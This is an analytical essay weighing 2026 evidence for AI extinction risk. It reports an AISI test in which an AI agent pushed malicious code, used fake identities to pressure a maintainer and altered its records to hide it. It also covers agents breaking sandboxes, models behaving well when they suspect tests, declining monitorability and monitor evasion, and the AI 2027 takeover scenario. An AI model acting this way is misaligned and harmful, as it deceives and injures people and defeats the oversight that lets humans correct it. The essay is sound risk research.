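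Models also fail at things that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google collected 544 such questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time over repeated tries and close variants of a question. This weakens the idea that a system able to do week-long projects must also be reliable at simple tasks. The result is less reassuring about safety, because an unreliable system can still do harm when it succeeds.

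Company data also suggest that AI agents do less well on real work than benchmark-based estimates imply. OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data with estimates of METR's horizon that forecasters derive from other benchmarks. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data suggested and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the tasks staff handed over may have been impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the gap, and Naam was criticising extrapolations more than METR's own measurements. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour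 horizon can do office tasks that take a person 27 hours.

### AI that speeds up AI research

METR also tested models on more open-ended AI research tasks. It asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier.

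AI may already be accelerating research without being able to do all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusions from internal evidence at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI's own contribution probably accounted for most of the speedup. It saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration.

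Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Doubling the pace of research would lead to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement sped up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but admits that the estimates could be wrong.

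### The attack on an open-source project

There is much less evidence about what AI systems pursue than about what they can do. The most striking case happened in July 2026 at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff were comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks for measuring hacking ability. Seven models made 122 attempts at a security challenge.

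AISI's *Incident Report* says that staff deliberately gave the agents open internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and deliberately switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The public versions of these models do not run under those conditions.

In ten of the attempts, agents took action against real people or organisations outside the simulation. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single attempt. Mythos 5 therefore took such action in nine of its 43 attempts, or about one in five. The attempts were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. One agent carried out most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

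In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project, created fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

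The agents had no instructions either to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. In some attempts, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. This explains only part of the behavior, because agents in other attempts did the same even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge legitimately.

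A model might also attack because it thinks the situation is an exercise. AISI replayed the scenario to test this and published the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. When researchers asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. The replays make it less likely that the model misunderstood the situation, but they don't rule it out, since a model can doubt what testers tell it. Anthropic's own assessment that month called the original conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

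The incident was part of a test, but its targets were real people, so it counts partly as observation. It is good evidence that an AI system can describe an action as harmful and take it anyway, as MIRI and others had argued. It also shows instrumental behaviour, because the agent deceived people to complete its task. But AISI had chosen the task, and the agent showed no aim beyond finishing it. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's systems, unlike the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment the same month. Neither incident revealed a goal that required human deaths.

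### Fewer breaches in newer models

Later models did better. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often. Anthropic also ran tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see how often a model would use passwords or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) gives the results:

| Model | Share of scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
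|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

A drop of more than 90% suggests developers can correct bad conduct once they know about it. This counts against the view that capable systems inevitably get worse. A rate of 3.1% would still mean 31 breaches in 1,000 such scenarios, though the weakened sandbox makes breaches easier than normal.

The improvement may have come from Mythos 5.2 suspecting that it was being tested. It voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. When AISI tested a pre-release version, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

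Nobody has shown that suspicion caused most of the improvement. A model that almost always suspects it is being tested, even during real work, might behave well then too. The result makes a low breach rate weaker evidence of safety than it would have been a few years ago, but it doesn't prove that the model is hiding something.

### Whether people notice in time

AISI's security team discovered the attack on the morning of 28 July, three days after the unwanted behaviour began, when it spotted unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI was not monitoring the agents as they worked. AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

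The institute then paused its riskiest hacking tests, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour by the time iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* appeared. MIRI doubts that anyone would be able to make such changes after a failure involving a superintelligence.

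Live monitoring often means using one AI model to watch another. The monitor reads an agent's actions, the reasoning the agent writes as it works, or both, and can block an action before it causes harm. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch its undesirable behavior. In tests of models before release, they tracked the properties that monitorability depends on and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

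AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several worrying trends. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. They have also become better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when researchers ask them to. When AISI told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

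These results come from tests, and in the last two cases the researchers had asked for the behaviour. The results do not show that models hide their intentions without being asked. But a misaligned system would need these abilities to hide its intentions, and AISI thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning as a source of evidence. The trend also matters regardless of an AI system's goals, because a system that is hard to monitor is hard to correct even when its mistakes are unintentional.

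### Breaking into a simulated company

The evidence about AI systems' means of causing harm is strongest for attacks on computer networks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December AISI had built a harder simulated network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

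Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. If its true success rate in these conditions were below about 78%, the probability of 12 successes in a row would be under 5%. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. Constantin also reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience.

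The test conditions made the model's task much easier. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In a real company, defenders might notice the intrusion and stop it. The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a company. But defended targets are not always safe, as July's breach of Hugging Face's servers showed.

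A system that can break into networks could steal money or run copies of itself on other people's computers, either of which would help it escape control. But these abilities would not give it a way to kill everyone, or even to keep itself running if people started to disconnect data centres.

### Nuclear, biological and climate routes

Of the three routes to extinction in RAND's 2025 study, nuclear war was the least likely to succeed. The researchers judged that even a war that used all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, with the fallout and the nuclear winter that might follow, would probably leave survivors, whom an AI would also have to kill to cause extinction.

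The other two routes also face obstacles. An engineered disease would have to be almost always fatal and reach isolated communities. Ordinary warming seemed unlikely to kill everyone, but deliberate climate change could use industrial gases, some of which trap thousands of times more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Enough of them might make the planet uninhabitable. Making that much would take large factories and a long time, which would give people a chance to find out and stop it.

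The researchers concluded that an AI system would need to meet four conditions to cause extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and survive without human maintenance. The extinction argument does not require the first condition, since the superintelligence MIRI imagines could kill people as a side effect. The other three apply whatever the system's objective. Present AI has shown some ability to deceive people, but it has shown nothing close to the ability to run the world's physical systems or survive without maintenance.

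A study like RAND's is a good guide to what known technology could do, but a much weaker one to what a superintelligence might invent, because its researchers can only examine routes to extinction that they can think of. MIRI would answer that a superintelligence could find others. That is possible, but the possibility is not evidence that other routes exist.

AI that can answer difficult biology questions does not necessarily help beginners do laboratory work. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, even with access to the internet. In a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 beginners attempted laboratory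 tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. Of those who could use AI, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The models were from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. Together, the two studies support concern that AI could help a terrorist who has some training, especially as test scores keep rising. They provide little direct evidence that AI could help anyone create a disease that kills everybody, which no natural disease has done and which would be hard even for experts to make.

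Present robots also limit what AI systems could do without people. *World Robotics 2025*, from the International Federation of Robotics, counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024. Most repeat set movements in factories where people install, supply and repair them. The ground robots that carry out thousands of missions in Ukraine still have human operators. Vision is another weakness. In Humanity's First Exam, mistakes about what a picture showed accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with those than with text. A system that often misjudges a simple picture would struggle to run a power station or a mine, although cheaper and better robots could change this within years.

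### Which premises have gained support

| Premise | What AI has done outside a simulation | What tests have drawn out | What remains extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People will build AI far more capable than themselves | It has sped up research at Anthropic, by METR's estimate | Completing long tasks with checkable answers | Outdoing people at nearly all intellectual work |
| Its goals may conflict with human survival | Attacks on real people and companies during tests | Attacks that continued when researchers said the target was real | A lasting goal that human survival would obstruct |
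| People may fail to notice or correct this in time | Three days of unwanted behaviour before anyone noticed | Better control over what its reasoning reveals | Failure to detect a system that is hiding its aims |
| It could acquire the means to kill or disempower everyone | A break-in at another AI company | Taking over a hardened simulated network | Control of the physical world, or a disease without survivors |

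The premise about capability gained the most support in 2026. The growth in time horizons and the jump on the Remote Labor Index make it harder to argue that AI will stay near its present level, even if it performs much worse at office work than on benchmarks. They don't establish that superintelligence will arrive by any particular date.

The premise that people may fail to notice has also become more plausible, mainly because the usual ways of checking on AI are weakening as AI becomes more capable. So far, people have caught the worst known incidents before they caused great harm. Nobody can be sure how many other incidents people missed, so AISI went back through its old transcripts.

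The evidence on goals supports only a narrower version of the premise. AI systems sometimes pursue a task in ways their developers would forbid, including by deceiving people, but no one has found a system with a stable goal of its own that conflicts with human survival. Within months, developers also reduced the misbehavior they could measure. Probably the most important open question about this premise is whether they reduced the underlying tendency or only its appearance in tests.

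The claim that AI would have the means to cause human extinction has the least direct evidence of any part of the argument. AI can now do things on computer networks that would have seemed far-fetched in 2024, which makes a serious loss of control easier to imagine. But extinction would also require physical abilities that no AI system has shown, and the known ways of causing it would be difficult even for a government that wanted to.

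## How rivalry, weapons and loss of control are supposed to lead to one another

The dystopian narrative is frightening largely because it links a race for power, killer robots and a superintelligence beyond human control as causes and effects. In this account, rivals neglect safety to stay ahead and give machines control of weapons to keep up with each other, thereby arming the system that destroys them. Each of these steps needs its own evidence.

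*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest popular version of the story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with four co-authors in April 2025. It proceeds almost month by month and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

### The plot of *AI 2027*

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain focuses on AI that can do AI research because it wants to beat China and its American competitors. Its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each help build the next. China pools its companies' research and steals Agent-2, but has far fewer chips.

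By September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking roughly 50 times as fast as a person. Training rewarded Agent-4 mainly for succeeding at tasks, and for honesty only where someone could check. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the system is working against the company and wants to stop using it. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the team's memo, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

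Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins officials' trust with good advice and ordinary lobbying, and persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons. China's AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. American commanders put aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, and both countries build vast robot factories managed by AI. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace deal that is secretly a bargain between themselves. Their joint successor releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, and drones kill the few survivors.

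AI 2027 also has an ending in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. The two endings split at the committee's vote, so in the scenario the race leads to extinction only because a small group of people decides that losing the lead is the greater danger.

### How the forecast has held up

The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median estimates were somewhat later, a difference that press coverage often missed. After they updated their forecasts in December 2025, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that articles like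 this contained "substantial errors".

By April 2026 the forecasts had moved back towards earlier dates. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his co-author Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it.

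A few months later, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, judged that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They were grading their own work, but they recorded misses. In the scenario, China's government merges its AI projects and gives computing power top priority in mid-2026, and they acknowledged that this had not happened. They said their biggest predictive error was overestimating how much the public would care about AI by then.

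In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, also criticised the method behind the original dates for relying heavily on a curve in which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months. The assumption therefore guarantees a dramatic result within about four years, almost regardless of how capable AI is at the start. The authors now count disagreement over this curve among the "huge weaknesses" of the method, and give more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers.

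Kokotajlo estimates that AI doubles programmers' speed, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speedup. The extra speed would have to grow from 1 to 19 times the speed without AI, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. But his rough lower bound for the present speedup is only 1.04 times, and starting from there would take almost nine doublings, or nearly four years.

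These forecasts are about how fast AI improves. They don't test whether a company would keep using a system it suspected or whether commanders would hand over their weapons, because the scenario places those events in late 2027 and 2028. China's failure to behave as predicted is more relevant so far, because it suggests that rivals do not always respond to a race as quickly as the scenario requires.

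### A model of a race to disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of the idea that rivalry leads to carelessness. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, regardless of the precautions the losers took.

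A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the model, teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If two teams with µ = 2 and e = 1 don't know even their own capabilities, each has a 50% chance of winning. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance by half a point. It would also add one point of disaster risk in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

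In another case, both teams know both capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader took full precautions, its rival could overtake it by giving up a little over 0.3 of safety and still have a good chance of success. The leader therefore cuts its precautions until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the rival. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over every possible lead, the risk is 42%.

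The formulas give these risks for three races in which µ is 2:

| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity make these races more dangerous, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know about each other's progress, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has an extra reason to cut corners. OpenBrain's committee is in much the same position, because it knows that DeepCent is two months behind.

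The percentages depend heavily on the inputs. Lowering µ from 2 to 1, which makes skill matter less and risk-taking matter more, raises the risk for two completely ignorant teams from zero to 50%. None of these figures is a forecast, because nobody knows what µ or e would be for real companies.

### What the racing model leaves out

In the model, safety measures always slow a team down. A reader of the paper pointed out in *AI arms race*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that teams may need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. An agent that lies about having finished its work, for example, is both dangerous and a poor product. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model.

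The model is also a race in which the first team to finish gets everything, so being slightly behind is as bad as being far behind. Today's leading companies overtake one another every few months and all keep selling their products, so a short delay does them much less harm. Executives would have a stronger incentive to cut corners if they believed, as OpenBrain's do, that one more advance would give the winner a permanent lead.

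The model is too optimistic about how developers weigh danger. Its teams know exactly how much danger each cut to safety adds, and they count a disaster as a total loss. Real developers may underestimate the danger, and most of the people a disaster would harm have no say in the decision.

The finding about information seems to conflict with what some of the scenario's writers now recommend. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal by Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their work. In the racing model, rivals would learn from that openness how close they are.

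But the teams in the model cannot make a deal. A slowdown would need inspectors who can detect cheating, and Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. Openness about capabilities could therefore be harmful while rivals are racing freely but essential once they have agreed to slow down.

### What companies have done under pressure

There is some evidence that competition has reduced safety work. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. Leike was a manager with a grievance, and the newspaper relied on unnamed sources. Better tools can also make a shorter test as thorough as a longer one, though a few days leaves little time to investigate anything unexpected.

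OpenAI's policy is clearer evidence. That same month, the company revised its safety framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival. Even so, the policy lets one company's carelessness lower another's standards, much as in the racing model.

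In September 2026, however, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had been releasing models at "breakneck speed" (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), with GPT-6 Astra early in the month and two more models a few weeks later. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

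A company that always put speed first would have released the model. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons not to sell one that deceives its users, and it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. The decision shows that a leading company can cancel a planned release during a close race, but giving up the lead for a year would be much harder.

Heads of AI companies have said they would like to slow down together. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on 12 September calling for cooperation across the industry, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four men's companies in a federal court in California. The subscribers claim that an agreement to slow down together breaks competition law and makes their subscriptions less valuable, but they don't object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani,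 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

The lawsuit cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is evidence that people inside the industry feel the pressure the racing model describes. The case also shows an obstacle to one remedy that Armstrong and colleagues suggest, an agreement among teams to take fewer risks. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the American government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them.

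So far the suit contains only allegations, and public agreement with an essay doesn't show that anyone slowed down. But individual companies have shown signs of restraint. A headline beside Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) said OpenAI had paused training for a second time after its agents again escaped a sandbox. Rivalry pushes companies towards carelessness, but executives still have some choice about how much risk to take.

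### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Rivalry could also lead armies to automate decisions about force. Robert Work asked about a case in which enemies "go to Terminators" and the machines decide faster, "even if they're bad" at it (quoted in full by Reynolds). A commander who fears losing to a faster enemy may accept worse decisions in order to act faster.

Researchers have tested how language models behave in such crises. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had models run eight imaginary countries, and found that several of the models tended to escalate. Those models are now long out of date. Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate experiment at King's College London, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers.

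Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model.

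Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. In all 21 games, no model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. When one side took nuclear action, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

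In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won 75% of its games. A model that seems cautious in one test may therefore behave very differently when it is about to lose, which is when a government would most need it to be cautious.

The 95% figure may somewhat overstate how often the models deliberately used nuclear weapons. It counts every game that reached tactical nuclear use or any higher level on Payne's scale, and two of those higher levels are threats and final warnings rather than strikes. The rates for individual models also include accidents.

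The experiment also had no human players for comparison. Its instructions encouraged boldness by describing one leader as tolerant of risk and telling some players that their opportunity might not come again. No lives were at stake, and the models may have treated the crisis as a game to win. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios. He also writes that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions". The results are a good reason not to trust these models' advice in a crisis, but they are weak evidence of how likely a nuclear war is.

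### Who decides to launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should control these decisions. Russia joined neither statement. These political commitments are not legally binding and did not come with inspections.

The promises also cover only the final decision to launch. A president who must decide within minutes depends on information from warning systems and on the options advisers present. AI could influence both without having the authority to launch. If software wrongly indicated an attack and recommended an immediate response, a person might order it without breaking any of the promises.

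In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles. His judgment helped because he had time and a reason to doubt the computer. An officer who had less time and had seen the system give correct warnings for years might have trusted it.

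The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter for a war in which its leaders were dead or out of contact. If sensors detected nuclear explosions, authority to launch could pass to a few officers in a bunker. Fear of a surprise attack led the designers to automate much of the process, but they left the final launch decision to people. Rivalry can therefore lead a state to automate much of a process without automating all of it, whereas *AI 2027* assumes that rivalry would lead to full automation.

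### Would a hostile AI need killer robots?

In *AI 2027*, disease kills almost everyone. Drones only hunt down the people it missed, such as submarine crews. The arms race helps the AI mainly by leading the US and Chinese governments to build robot factories. By the end of 2028 these are producing a million robots a month, and the AI will eventually be able to manage without human workers.

In this narrative, ordinary robots matter more than armed ones, because a superintelligence with enough robots for mining, manufacturing and repairs could make weapons later. A treaty against autonomous weapons would not stop it from acquiring those robots.

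Today's autonomous drones would also be hard for a hostile AI to take over. Crews have to charge, load and launch them, and a drone without a radio can't receive new orders in flight from its owner or an intruder. An attacker could tamper with its software before launch, but weapons on a shared network would be easier to take over, even if people normally operate them. The risk of takeover therefore probably depends more on a weapon's connections than on whether it selects its own targets.

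Autonomous weapons would still help a hostile AI seize power. Taking power by force usually requires soldiers to obey, and soldiers can refuse, like the missile crews in *WarGames* who don't turn their keys. An army of machines would remove that obstacle for a superintelligence or a human dictator, so campaigners against killer robots and researchers who worry about loss of control share an interest in preventing one.

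### How a chain of steps affects the odds

Very little data exists on any of these connections. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies of AI's effects. Of those about existential risk, 86% were conceptual.

Even so, multiplying the chances of separate steps, as Joseph Carlsmith did for the extinction argument, is a useful check. Suppose the popular story needs four things to happen:

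1. Rivalry makes developers neglect safety.
2. They lose control of a very capable system.
3. Armies have by then given machines the power to kill.
4. The system uses those machines to cause human extinction.

A story can be unlikely as a whole even if every step seems convincing. If each of the four steps has a 50% chance, assuming that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. At 80% per step it is about 41%, and at 30% it is less than 1%.

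In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview about his own scenario, Lifland accepted that vague claims are more likely to be true than detailed ones, but said it is valuable to offer specific hypotheses even if a particular one is unlikely. For example, the scenario's committee vote of six to four in October 2027 is unlikely to happen, and its absence would be only weak evidence against the broader worry.

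Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a risk look too small, because the same condition may make every step more likely. If, for example, AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of four steps has an 80% chance if it is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow, then each step has a 50% chance on average. Multiplying those averages gives about 6%. The correct answer is about 21%, the average of the chance that all four steps happen under fast progress (41%) and under slow progress (0.2%). The 6% is too low because once one step has happened, progress is probably fast, and the later steps are therefore more likely.

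Disaster may also come by more than one route, such as an engineered disease, a war that automated systems escalate, or a gradual loss of human influence. If three routes were independent and each had a 6.25% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9375³, or almost 18%.

Real routes are rarely independent. If all three began with the same 50% step, such as developing a sufficiently powerful AI, the total probability would be about 17%, and adding more routes that began with that step could never raise it above 50%. People who list many ways for AI to cause a catastrophe should therefore say which steps those routes share. Preventing a shared step would reduce the risk more than blocking any single route.

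Not all the routes include the third step in the popular story, in which armies give machines the power to kill. A hostile system that could use a disease would not need armed machines. If each step has a 50% probability, the version without killer robots has three steps instead of four and is twice as likely, at 12.5% rather than about 6%.

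## What the story does to public opinion and policy

Critics say the dystopian narrative frightens people out of proportion to the danger, distracts them from harm AI is already doing, and serves the companies that repeat it. Researchers have tested the distraction claim most directly and found little support for it. The other two claims are harder to dismiss. Many people agree that AI could end humanity when a pollster suggests it, but few bring it up themselves, and candidates in the American elections of November 2026 talked more about the cost of living.

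### What people say when pollsters ask about extinction

In a 2023 survey of Americans, 47.9% agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", according to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). In the same research, 57.2% agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems". If the same people answered both questions, at least one in 20 agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people could control AI and still use it to kill everyone. But respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them.

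Other wordings produce different answers. The same year, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and only 4% picked AI, far fewer than picked nuclear war. In mid-2025, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 43% were somewhat or very concerned. People can be concerned about a possibility without thinking it likely, so the YouGov figure doesn't show that belief in extinction from AI had fallen since 2023.

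Few people mention AI unprompted. The unsigned article *What the public really thinks about AI* cites a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, in which voters listed their own five priorities for the government in 2026. Only 3% mentioned technology, AI or social media. In another survey, by Navigator, 7% named AI as a top-five issue.

It is unclear whether the public has become more or less afraid of losing control of AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Seismic Foundation figures in which the share of people concerned about this fell from 67% to 36% in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, co-written by two people from the same foundation, describes the concern as steady at around 60% in various polls. The figures may come from differently worded questions.

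### Rival weapons and frightening films

Opinion about killer robots also depends on what the pollster mentions. In late 2020, Ipsos polled people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It explained that lethal autonomous weapons attack "without human intervention", unlike drones whose targets people select, but did not mention that an enemy might have them too. It then asked, "How do you feel about the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems in war?" About 61% were against it and 21% in favour.

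In two survey experiments for *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans' support for autonomous weapons depended on the circumstances described to them. Support for developing the weapons rose significantly among people who read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. People also became much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops.

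The killer-robot and arms-race parts of the dystopian story can push public opinion in opposite directions. Many people object to the idea of machines deciding whom to kill, but hearing that a rival is building such machines gives them a reason to want some too. Campaigners who warn of an arms race to win support for a ban may therefore strengthen the case for joining the race.

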